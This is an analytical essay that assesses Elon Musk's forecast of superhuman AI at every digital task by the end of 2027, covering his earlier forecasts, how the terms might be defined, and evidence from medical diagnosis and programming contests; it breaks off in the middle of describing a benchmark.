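# Judging Elon Musk's forecast of superhuman AI at all digital tasks by the end of 2027

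## What did Musk predict, and how have his earlier forecasts turned out?

Elon Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which also develops artificial intelligence (AI) under the name Grok. On 31 August 2026 he forecast on X, the social network he owns, that AI would surpass people at everything digital by the end of 2027. Digital work is, roughly, work done entirely on a computer, such as programming, bookkeeping or drafting a contract. If Musk is right, AI will be better than office workers at much of their current work within sixteen months of his post. Such forecasts are common in the AI industry, and he has made several before. He didn't say how this one should be tested or who should judge it, so anyone checking it must first work out what he committed himself to.

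### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a computer program that nobody writes line by line. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, feed it enormous quantities of text, code and images, and adjust the numbers until the program predicts that material well. Further training then gets it to follow instructions and work through problems. Grok is a family of models, and so are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. In December 2026 the strongest models open to the public are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The best models that anyone may download and run come from Chinese companies and trail by some months. The leading companies also hold stronger models that they have not released. (Those would presumably count for Musk's purposes, since he wrote about what AI can do and not about what is on sale, though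 outsiders would have trouble checking.)

On its own, a model takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. Someone gives it a goal, such as finding out why a website keeps crashing. The model picks a step, such as opening a file or running a program, and the software carries it out and feeds back the result. This repeats until the model stops and returns its work. Most paid work at a computer takes many steps like these, so the abilities of agents matter more to the forecast than the quality of single answers.

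A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A programming benchmark might consist of several hundred known bugs from real software, scored by the share that a model repairs. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems with each other. To compare AI systems with people, they also have to give people of known skill the same tasks under the same conditions. Otherwise, we can't tell whether an AI that scores 90% is superhuman, because a good professional might score 60% or 99%.

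### The post of 31 August

Musk wrote the one-sentence post in reply to Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of Vercel, a company whose services developers use to build and host websites. Musk predicted that AI "will be able to do anything digital" and do it "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". He explained in brackets that "digital" meant anything "that doesn't require shaping atoms". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced the post two days later in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

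Musk listed no professions in that sentence. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reported that he had named coding, research, writing, analysis, design, legal work, accounting, customer support and scientific modelling, but it credited the list to "a summary of the exchange circulating on X", so the list is second-hand at best. The newspaper also reported that Musk had brought up an old remark by Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, about AI's aptitude for hacking. Neither the list nor the remark appears in the post as Marcus reproduced it, though Musk may well have mentioned Page elsewhere in the exchange. The list is a reasonable guess at what "anything digital" would include, but it would be a mistake to judge the forecast by those nine fields, because Musk may not have named them and "anything" also covers tasks such as translating poetry and playing online poker.

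The Free Press Journal softened the claim in another way, writing that AI would "match or exceed" human capability in "nearly every category" of digital work. Musk wrote neither "match" nor "nearly". An AI that equalled a competent accountant and lawyer but did badly at a few odd jobs could satisfy the paraphrase, but it would not meet the claim in Musk's post.

### Two restatements in September

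The day after the post, Musk spoke by video to a meeting of the G20 group of large economies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which the local television station covered in ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026). The news agency IANS (2026) quoted him directly. "At some point next year", he predicted, AI would be "Stockfish-level good" at writing software, so that no human could compete with it. (Stockfish is a chess program that beats the strongest human players.)

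*Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, gives a broader version of the same talk. It says Musk expects AI to become outstanding at programming, engineering design and other digital fields within 12 to 18 months, and to handle nearly all digital tasks at a Stockfish level by the end of 2027. In the words IANS quoted, Musk applies the chess comparison only to software. A direct quotation is a safer guide than a paraphrase, so it seems best to read Musk as forecasting invincibility in programming and something less definite elsewhere. The 12-to-18-month window is also looser than the post, since counting from 1 September 2026 it runs to as late as the beginning of March 2028.

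Musk gave the same audience some very large figures for the growth of world output, and also warned of an electricity shortage. He expected AI chips to need at least 15 gigawatts more power than would be available in 2027, because chip production was growing by 40 to 50% a year while power supply outside China grew by only 10 to 20%. A shortage would first limit how many copies of a model companies can run, and only later, by slowing the training of new models, how good the best one gets. So he could be right about both the shortage and superhuman AI by the end of 2027, but anyone who expects the shortage has at least one reason to allow for delay in what the industry achieves that year.

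Later in September, Musk allowed for some delay. The AI researcher François Chollet had argued in 2021 that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science over the next 10 to 20 years, and he now wrote that this was "looking obvious by the day". According to Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, Musk replied that Chollet's timeline was "conservative" and that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or "maybe 2028, at the latest".

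This changes the deadline by a year. The August forecast can be judged on 1 January 2028, but under the wording of his reply to Chollet, Musk could claim another twelve months. The reply also makes the forecast broader, and so harder to meet, because "all fields" drops the restriction to digital work. Chollet's examples included chemistry, biology and archaeology, which involves physical excavation. Mehta pointed out that it is unclear what it would mean for AI to "beat" a field. The August post is the better text to judge Musk by because it has a firm date and a stated limit. The September reply is useful mainly as a sign that, about three weeks later, he held the date less firmly than the post suggests.

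### The earlier dates

Musk's best-known earlier forecast comes from an interview on X in April 2024. He guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported the forecast for Fortune at the time, and Marcus has since printed the passage in full. Musk also hedged in the same interview, saying "probably next year, within two years", as quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk says AGI will be smarter than the smartest humans*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) The hedged version set a deadline of April 2026, or the end of 2026 on TweakTown's generous reading.

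Musk based his 2024 forecast on growth in the computing hardware devoted to AI, which he thought was at least tenfold every year and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, along with many software breakthroughs. The growth figure he gave the G20 for chip production in 2026 was much lower, at 40 to 50% a year. The two figures measure different things, and a count of chips ignores the greater speed of newer ones. Even so, the growth he called "insane" in 2024 is much steeper than the growth he now describes, yet he still puts superhuman AI about as far in the future as he did in 2024.

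Six months after that interview, he put the claim in terms of tasks. At an investment conference in Riyadh, he predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can do within a year or two (Fortune, 2024). Of his earlier forecasts, this is the most similar to the 2026 post, because it concerns what AI can do rather than how intelligent it is. It did not exclude physical work, and it failed because two years later robots still could not do most of the manual jobs that people do. When Marcus consulted the roboticist Rodney Brooks in September 2026 about Musk's plans for humanoid robots, Brooks replied that no deployed humanoid came anywhere near 1% of a person's productivity. Brooks was exaggerating for effect, but the forecast's failure doesn't depend on the exact figure.

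In June 2025, Musk thought digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, failing that, "next year for sure". *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's yearly review on the discussion forum LessWrong, records this forecast. Mehta is the best source for the oldest date, from 2017, and for what Musk told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2026. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported another forecast in June 2026, in the week when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.

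| When | What Musk forecast | By when | Had the date passed by 5 December 2026? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | AI outperforms people at everything | Around 2030 to 2040 | No | Mehta |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | "Probably" the end of 2025 | Yes | Marcus, Morris |
| October 2024 | AI able to do anything a human can do | One to two years, so October 2026 | Yes | Fortune |
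| June 2025 | Superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything" | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | 2025 yes; 2026 had 26 days left | Taylor |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | As early as the end of 2026 | Not quite | Mehta |
| June 2026 | AI smarter than humans | One to two years, so June 2028 | No | NDTV |

Mehta concluded from these dates that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking", while Marcus concluded that it keeps slipping, because they are looking at different periods. Between 2017 and 2024, Musk moved his predicted date at least five years earlier. Since April 2024 he has moved it later, from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027, with 2028 now as a fallback. In nearly every forecast since 2024, the latest date he gave was between sixteen months and two years away.

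### Judging the forecast for 2025

Taylor assessed a short version of the 2025 forecast, in which Musk wrote in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. She rated it "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult". "Jagged" means that AI systems are very strong at some things and weak at others, in a pattern unlike any person's. A model may have broader knowledge of law, medicine and chemistry than any individual alive and still fail at something a child could do. Whether such a system is "smarter" than a given human depends on how one weighs its strengths against its weaknesses, which Musk did not specify.

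Her hesitation seems right, and it doesn't come from hostility to AI. In the same review she marked one of her own forecasts false because she had underestimated the progress of language models. She also found that most of the predictions she checked about 2025 had been too optimistic, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September. She warned that this is partly because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from it. Musk's miss was therefore fairly typical of such predictions.

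The newer forecast is in one respect easier to judge than the one Taylor struggled with. "Smarter than any one human" can be read as an average across abilities, so that brilliance at chemistry makes up for clumsiness elsewhere. But "anything digital", taken literally, covers every digital task, so the forecast would be wrong if people still beat every AI at even one of them at the end of 2027.

### Marcus's charge, and how far it goes

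Marcus is a long-standing critic of the AI industry's promises, and he saw nothing new in the August post. All Musk had done, he wrote, was "quietly push back the date, from 2025 to 2027". He accused Musk of doing this habitually, with self-driving cars as well as with AI, and of missing always in the direction that lifts his share prices. He blamed journalists too, for passing on each new date without examining the old ones. (He has offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each of the two forecasts, and got no answer either time.)

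The part about dates is correct. Musk did not mention in the post that he had expected something similar by the end of 2025. But "all he did" is an overstatement, because he changed the content of the forecast along with the date. The exemption for physical work is new since October 2024, and it removes the part of that forecast that failed most obviously. Requiring AI to be superhuman at every digital task is also stricter than requiring it to be smarter overall. Someone could reasonably have accepted either forecast and rejected the other.

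The claim about motive is harder to assess. Musk certainly has a financial interest in optimistic forecasts, because SpaceX sells AI and had listed on the stock market by July 2026, and investors pay more for a company they expect to have superhuman AI soon. Marcus's evidence is that Musk's errors are always too early. But a sincere optimist would make the same errors, and some of what Musk says doesn't help him sell AI. At the Riyadh conference where he made the October 2024 forecast, he also put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, according to Fortune.

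A motive, like a bad record, is a reason to trust the forecaster less, but it can't show that the forecast is false. Whether AI surpasses people at digital work by December 2027 depends on what the systems can do by then, not on Musk's mistakes in 2024. Someone who always predicts a thing "within two years" will eventually be right if it happens at all, but that won't reflect good judgement, and his earlier misses are weak evidence about the date. Only Musk's two forecasts from 2024 have fully run out, and since they cover roughly the same event and period, they count as closer to one miss than two. The fact that Musk in particular named 2027 should therefore carry almost no weight, and a fair reader would judge the forecast by looking at the AI.

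There is some evidence that Musk will admit a mistake. In September 2025 he dismissed Anthropic's chances of ever winning, but in July 2026 he wrote that he had been "clearly wrong" about the company and that it was "obviously currently the leader in AI" (Zimmermann, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). This counts against the idea that he only says what helps his own shares. It counts a little less because he was praising a customer as well as a competitor: he was writing in a discussion on X of Anthropic's use of SpaceX's computing infrastructure, according to The News International's *Elon Musk changes tune on Anthropic, calls it ‘leader in AI’* (2026). The admission was also about which company was ahead, and he has made no similar admission about the dates he has forecast.

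He also did not stick to it for long. *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6* (Terzo, 2026) reports that on 12 August he declared his own new model "objectively" number one. Within days, according to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), he told the staff of Cursor, a maker of programming tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that his AI company had "fallen behind". Pearl was relaying a report by The Information based on five unnamed insiders, so the details may be off. But if it is roughly accurate, Musk gave the public and his employees opposite descriptions, in the same month, of his company's current position, which he was well placed to check.

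Musk has since made a much shorter-term forecast. On 24 September, he said that SpaceX would have a model at the level of Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months and could reach the top of the field in six, according to Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). On 5 December, less than three weeks before the three months were up, the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

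## What would count as digital work, and as superhuman performance?

Musk predicted that AI would be "superhuman" at work that doesn't require "shaping atoms", so people outperforming AI at physical work wouldn't count against his forecast. The meaning of "superhuman" probably matters more than this limit, because AI could surpass a typical accountant years before it surpasses the world's best team of accountants.

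### Counting the jobs that need only a computer

Economists had to draw a similar line in 2020, when COVID-19 closed workplaces and it became important to know how many people could work from home. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated the number for the United States using O*NET, a database of almost 1,000 occupations sponsored by the Department of Labor. It includes surveys of workers, typically with about 25 respondents per question in each occupation. They picked fifteen conditions that would each rule out working from home, such as workers using email less than once a month, spending most of their time walking or running, or rating handling objects as very important. If an occupation met even one condition, they classed all its jobs as impossible to do at home, and they counted the jobs in all other occupations as possible.

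By this method, 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average, so they accounted for 46% of wages. The share was 100% for computing and mathematical jobs, 97% for legal jobs, 54% for jobs in the sciences, 5% for healthcare practitioners and zero for construction. Dingel and Neiman regarded 37% as an upper bound, since their conditions rule out only the jobs that clearly can't be done from home. Some of their results are debatable, such as classing 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which looked sensible while schools were teaching online. Without teachers, the total would be about six percentage points lower.

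The 37% figure describes whole jobs, but Musk's forecast is about the tasks people do in them, so 37% doesn't measure the size of "anything digital". This table shows how an employment lawyer might spend a 45-hour week. The hours are invented, though the mix is ordinary.

| Task | Hours | Digital? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading documents and researching case law | 12 | Yes |
| Drafting contracts, letters and court papers | 12 | Yes |
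| Email, phone and video calls | 9 | Yes |
| Supervising a trainee in the office | 4 | Could move to a screen |
| Attending a hearing | 5 | Only if the court sits by video |
| Visiting a warehouse where a client's employee was hurt | 3 | No |

About 73% of this week is digital as it stands, and up to 93% could be if the firm and the court agreed. Dingel and Neiman's method would count all of it, because nearly every legal job passes their test. The method can also undercount digital work. A laboratory biologist may spend 25 hours a week on reading, statistics and writing, but if her 20 hours at the bench make handling objects important enough, her occupation fails the test and none of the 25 hours are counted. The method also leaves out the time nurses spend on notes and builders spend on invoices. The share of working time that is digital could therefore be higher or lower than 37%.

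In the Centre for Economic Policy Research version of *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman also warned that the jobs people can do at home probably depend on the jobs they can't. Digital tasks can depend on physical ones in the same way. The lawyer's letter about the accident is a digital product, but it relies on what she saw at the warehouse. An AI could draft the letter from a colleague's photographs. If a judge compares that draft with one the lawyer writes from the same photographs, the comparison is fair in that both had the same evidence, but the lawyer loses the first-hand observations she would normally have used.

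### Hard cases

A workable rule is that a task is digital if everything the worker takes in and delivers can pass through a computer. By this rule, negotiating by phone is digital but negotiating over dinner is not. A phone negotiation may depend on charm, patience and knowing what a pause means, but the two sides exchange only sound. Judges may have trouble finding good tests of such skills, though. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with people, reported large gaps in the available benchmarks for social abilities.

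The rule fails for some work with robots. Someone who digs a trench by remote control from an office sees only a screen and moves only a joystick, so all the inputs and outputs pass through a computer, but the digging still shapes atoms. Musk seems to regard robots as a separate matter. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his G20 talk, reports that he expects AI to need longer in the physical world than in software, and that he treats software quality as only one of three factors in a humanoid robot's usefulness, alongside its chip and the dexterity of its hands. So it seems fairest to leave out any task whose product is a physical change, even if a person could do it through a screen. This makes Musk's forecast easier to meet, since it excludes a lot of difficult work. Steering a simulated robot still counts as digital work, as does writing a real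 robot's control software or designing the part that it will make.

Laboratory science divides in the same way. Choosing an experiment and analysing the results are digital, but pipetting is not. An AI could order an experiment from a commercial laboratory by email, as a scientist can. In that case, judges should assess the choice of experiment and the interpretation of the results, and ignore the laboratory's work.

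Some digital work ends with an act that only a licensed person may perform, such as an engineer signing the plans for a bridge. An AI could not sign them even if it drew better plans than any engineer. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that AI ability should be defined by what a system could do, not by where people use it, because use also depends on legal and social hurdles. (This Morris works at Google DeepMind and is not the Fortune reporter.) That fits Musk's phrase "able to", so judges should compare the plans and ignore the signature. They should also leave out tasks that only a particular person can do, such as a witness giving evidence by video about what she saw, because no AI could ever do them and counting them would make the forecast false from the start.

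Some digital work involves waiting for events that nobody can speed up. An analyst may monitor a two-year drug trial entirely at a computer, but neither a human nor an AI can make the patients respond sooner. Any requirement that AI be faster than people should therefore count only working time. Long tasks are also hard to judge by Musk's deadline, because a model released in November 2027 could not finish a two-year task by the end of December. Judges could keep that version of the model unchanged and let it finish, but that would take until late 2029, and most people would want an answer sooner.

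### Choosing the human rival

The lowest standard in common use is the performance of an ordinary adult. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets artificial general intelligence at the level of "a well-educated adult", while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. These standards may suit a study of general intelligence, but they make little sense for professional work. Most adults can't draft a patent, so an AI could draft patents better than the average adult and still be worse than every patent lawyer.

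Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing AI only with adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. "Superhuman" means better than 100% of humans. An Exceptional system can still fall well short of that. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so an AI at the 99th percentile would still be worse than over 10,000 of them.

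Their examples suggest that even beating a champion may not be enough. They class Stockfish as superhuman at chess but put Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, one level lower. Deep Blue did beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but only by 3½ points to 2½. They put AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, on the same level as Deep Blue, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AlphaGo as superhuman in its one domain. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

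Comparing AI with the best individual is also statistically difficult. A sample of 200 programmers gives a decent estimate of the median programmer, but it almost certainly doesn't include the best one. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring AI to match the highest human score and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Ratings and tournaments identify the strongest chess players, but there is no such ranking of people who write employment contracts.

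Outperforming a team is an even higher standard. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* distinguishes AI at a typical professional's level from AI with the combined abilities of a large group of top experts, which no single person has. This matters because much digital work is too big for one person. Nobody writes a modern operating system or makes an animated feature film alone, so outperforming any individual at either task would not show much about an AI's abilities.

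The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", defines several of its milestones by what an employer would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

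A choice like this has the advantage of covering quality, speed, cost and reliability at once. But for the same reason, it can't establish that AI is better at each task, because a company might well prefer an AI that writes slightly worse code in a thousandth of the time.

The group's closest match to Musk's forecast is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which Lifland and colleagues define as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, but AI might do every office job well enough to satisfy employers and still fall short of the best people in many fields. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, a post on LessWrong, gives a fuller definition. It covers tasks that people can do remotely, and it requires the AI to be at least twice as fast as the experts and to cost no more than about five times as much.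 The post's author later explained the term as AI that one would strictly prefer to hire over any human expert, "putting aside narrow experience that's very specific to this job".

That exception is a big one, because experienced employees are often valuable for knowing one company's customers, files and past mistakes. Musk made no such exception, and he wrote "anything" where the forecasters write "virtually all", so his forecast is more demanding than theirs in those two respects. But it may require a smaller lead over humans than their definition of superintelligence, which in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is AI "much better than the best humans", because an AI that is only slightly better than humans is still superhuman.

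### The Stockfish standard in numbers

In his G20 talk, Musk did set a margin for software when he predicted AI that was "Stockfish-level good". Chess has a formula that gives this a number. The Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, predicts a player's average score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the expected score is

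E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With no lead, D is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the weaker player can expect about one point, perhaps from two draws. The best chess programs plausibly have an 800-point lead over the best people, but the true gap is uncertain because the programs earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.

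Suppose that judges compare 100 pairs of programs, one by AI and one by a top programmer, without knowing which is which, and that they prefer the AI's work 59 times. Solving the same formula for the lead gives 400 × log₁₀(0.59/0.41), or about 63 points. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov, 3½ out of 6, corresponds to about the same lead. The human programmer would still win 41 comparisons in 100, so competition would not have become pointless.

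The lead might be due to chance. If the two sides were equally good, a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 9% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the AI's true win rate runs from 49% to 69%, which just includes a tie. Winning 590 comparisons out of 1,000 would settle that doubt, but the estimated lead would still be 63 points.

A Stockfish-sized margin suits tasks with clear outcomes, such as making a program run faster without changing what it does. It doesn't suit essays, because people who compare two essays often disagree about which is better, whereas a chess game has a definite result. If judges pick the worse essay 15% of the time, an AI that always writes the better one will win only 85% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. For essays or logos, the most one can reasonably ask is that AI win clearly more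 than half of a large number of comparisons against the best people.

### What the human side is allowed

A recent medical study shows how much the verdict can depend on the conditions researchers set for the humans being compared with AI. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO in the journal Science. The system diagnoses step by step, as doctors do, by asking questions and ordering tests. Several AI "doctors" within it propose and debate diagnoses before it answers. In simulations of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it diagnosed 83% correctly.

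Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described this result as more than twice the accuracy of general physicians. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, also gave a ratio of 3.7. Both are correct because doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet got 36% right, while those without reference materials got 22%. Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) reports an earlier result on hard cases from the same journal, in which the system solved up to 85.5% and 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%. The AI's advantage thus ranges from 2.3-fold to more than fourfold, and nearly all of the difference comes from the doctors' scores.

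Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI the same access to tools. Researchers can't take away what a model learned from medical texts in training, so the doctors who could look things up provide the fairer comparison. Even they may not be the right comparison. According to 박, TechCrunch objected that the doctors were internists and generalists, whereas in a real hospital specialists or a team would handle such difficult cases. The study is good evidence that AI beats general doctors at these simulated diagnoses by a wide margin. The gap was narrower on cases from emergency departments, at 80% to 47%. The study doesn't show whether AI beats the best specialist or the best team.

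The simulation also turned a partly physical job into a digital one. Only 5% of healthcare practitioners' jobs passed Dingel and Neiman's test, mainly because these workers have to be near their patients. In the simulation, nobody could see or touch a patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the study did not establish any effect on patients' health, and Microsoft is turning to real patients at a Boston hospital to find out more. The missing evidence matters a great deal for medicine but less for Musk's forecast, because diagnosing a patient from a written record is a digital task, which doctors do whenever they give a second opinion by email. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), overstates a win over generalists.

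Letting the human side of the comparison use ordinary software, reference works and internet search, but no AI model, seems closest to what Musk meant. "Superhuman" normally means better than people, and when a programmer uses Claude, Claude does part of the work. However, many good lawyers and programmers will work with AI every day by 2027, so comparing AI with professionals who don't use it is in one sense artificial. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the human side may use AI, and suggest that it may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, they think a useful comparison would be with a driver who has modern safety aids. For someone who wants to know whether employing people is still worthwhile, a comparison with professionals who use AI is also relevant.

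### Attempts, costs and human help

Musk wrote that AI "will be able to" do these things, so his forecast could be correct even if few companies had adopted the technology by the end of 2027. Companies replacing many workers with AI that was cheaper but worse would not support the forecast.

It is less clear how often the AI has to succeed. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce very different results when it repeats a task. If an AI beats the best human expert on 40% of its attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.6^10, or about 99%. A company could publish the best attempt and call it superhuman, but if a human expert has to pick out that attempt, the AI hasn't done the task alone. A sensible rule is to count only the result that the system itself submits, and to use many tasks so that a lucky result carries little weight.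 Reliability also affects measurements of how long a task an AI can complete.

Musk also set no limit on time or money. Taken literally, his forecast would be right about contracts if an AI could write a better one than any lawyer after a month of computing and at a cost of $10 million, though few clients would accept those terms. The definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI limits the cost to about five times that of a human, which seems generous enough. It also requires double the human speed, which goes further than Musk's words, since an AI that worked at a human pace but did everything better would surely be superhuman. An AI that is faster but not better is more likely to cause arguments. Today's models write a passable report in minutes, and someone could call that superhuman on speed alone. But quality should come first, because the person relying on the report will care more about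 whether it's right.

He also wrote "AI" and not "an AI", which allows for a different system in each field. Stockfish could play chess, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins, and a language model could draft contracts. *From AGI to ASI* excludes such specialized systems from its definition of superintelligence, but Musk's post doesn't. Burnell and colleagues suggest judging a whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it. They admit that this makes the same model look more or less intelligent depending on the software, but that drawback hardly matters for Musk's forecast, since an AI that needs a calculator still counts as AI.

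How much human help the AI gets matters more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises definitions based on performance because they leave open whether a system must work autonomously, and in practice people often count results that someone had to coax out of the system. It shouldn't count as help when a client explains what she wants and answers reasonable questions, since she'd do the same for a human professional. But an expert who spots the AI's mistakes and tells it to try again is doing part of the work.

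Unreleased models should count only if their owners let outsiders test them.

### Why "anything" is so demanding

Suppose someone divides digital work into 50 fields, and AI has a 95% chance of being superhuman in each by the end of 2027. If the fields are independent, the chance that it is superhuman in all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. For a 50% chance of being superhuman in all of them, AI would need about a 98.6% chance in each.

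The fields aren't independent, because the same few models work in most of them and an advance in one will often come with advances in others. If AI always passed either every field or none, its chance of passing all 50 would be 95%. The true figure lies somewhere between 8% and 95%. However, 50 is arbitrary and probably too small, and dividing digital work into more fields would give AI more chances to fail. O*NET has almost 1,000 occupations, each with many tasks, and "anything" also includes digital tasks that nobody is paid for.

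*From AGI to ASI* describes the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, as an agent's average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle perform. Strengths can make up for weaknesses in such an average, as they can if the test is "smarter than any one human", but not if it is "anything".

Morris and colleagues think the pass mark for general ability should be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and we still call them generally intelligent. They add that nobody can list every task in advance, so a good benchmark would have to keep adding new ones. Such a benchmark suits a continuing research programme better than a forecast with a deadline. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that people can widen or narrow the set of tasks after the fact, and that the person making the claim often chooses the set.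 Musk has not specified one, so on 1 January 2028 he could point to a long list of AI victories while his critics pointed to some obscure task at which a hobbyist still did better, with no agreed rule to settle the dispute.

### Three readings

The forecast can bear at least three readings, which differ in the rival, in the range of work and in what would refute them.

| Reading | Whom AI must beat | At what | What would refute it |
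| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | The best person or team | Every digital task | One digital task that a person or team still does better |
| Professional | Qualified professionals | Nearly every kind of paid digital work | Several substantial kinds of paid work in which professionals still do better |
| Loose | Human experts | The leading tests in each main field of digital work | A main field in which experts still do better on the leading tests |

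The loose reading is the easiest to check because most of the tests already exist, but it is also the furthest from Musk's post. He predicted that AI would do digital work, and a test is at best a sample of that work, often with the awkward parts removed. Microsoft's study would come close to satisfying the loose reading for diagnosis if generalists counted as the experts, but it would show little about a specialist's work.

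The professional reading matters most in practice. If AI did nearly all paid digital work better than the people who now do it, few employers would care that a handful of geniuses were still ahead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the best defence of this kind of standard, which is that once a system produces expert-quality work across a wide range of paid tasks, insisting on something further can look like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact". The Free Press Journal interpreted Musk's forecast in roughly this professional sense.

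But the strict reading is closest to what he wrote. "Anything" has no exceptions, and "superhuman", in Morris and colleagues' scale, means better than every human. His comparison with Stockfish, at least for software, also suggests measuring AI against the best people rather than ordinary professionals. The post doesn't mention teams, but "anything digital" includes products that only teams can make, and for those the best human performance is a team's.

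A fair reading of Musk's one-sentence post allows a few trivial exceptions, because people use "anything" loosely. In InternetUA's account of the G20 talk, he expected AI to handle "practically any" task that doesn't involve moving atoms. It would be petty to declare him wrong because someone was still better at an obscure computer game. But even with such exceptions, the strict reading requires AI to beat the best people and teams at every digital task of any importance. The professional reading also lowers the standard of comparison from the best in the world to the merely qualified, and nothing Musk wrote supports that. If only the professional reading comes true by the end of 2027, he will have foreseen an enormous change but still overstated it.

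## Does AI write software better than the best programmers?

Musk set his highest standard for software, where he expects that at some point in 2027 no human will be able to compete with AI. In short programming contests, AI has already outscored the best human teams. For most other parts of a programmer's job, hardly anyone has tested AI and top programmers on the same task, so the evidence is indirect.

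Programmers write code to a specification, which is a description of what a program must do. They also find bugs, design large systems and maintain them for years as circumstances change. They have to work out what users need, which may not be what the users asked for.

### Writing code to a specification

Programming contests allow the most direct comparison because people and AI get the same problems. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, university teams had five hours for twelve problems, and the best team solved eleven. OpenAI's models solved all twelve within the same time limit, and Google's Gemini solved ten.

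Two months earlier, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak had won a contest with a different format, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, and an OpenAI model came second. The invited programmers had ten hours to find the best answer they could to a problem with no known perfect solution. That December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a shorter AtCoder contest of the same type against several hundred people, though an ordinary online contest is easier to win than a final. All of these problems take hours rather than months and have an exact scoring rule.

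AI also does well at ordinary web programming when the task is clearly defined. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Rails, a popular framework for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. Each run cost about $1.20 and took a median of 5.4 minutes. Few programmers could work that fast, but the leaderboard compares models only with each other, and a good Rails developer might well have got all 63 right.

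*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluator METR, covers much larger jobs. The agent gets a working program that it can run but not look inside, along with documentation and some sample tests. It must write a new program that behaves identically. An attempt counts as a solution only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the roughly one-third of tests that the agent doesn't see while it works.

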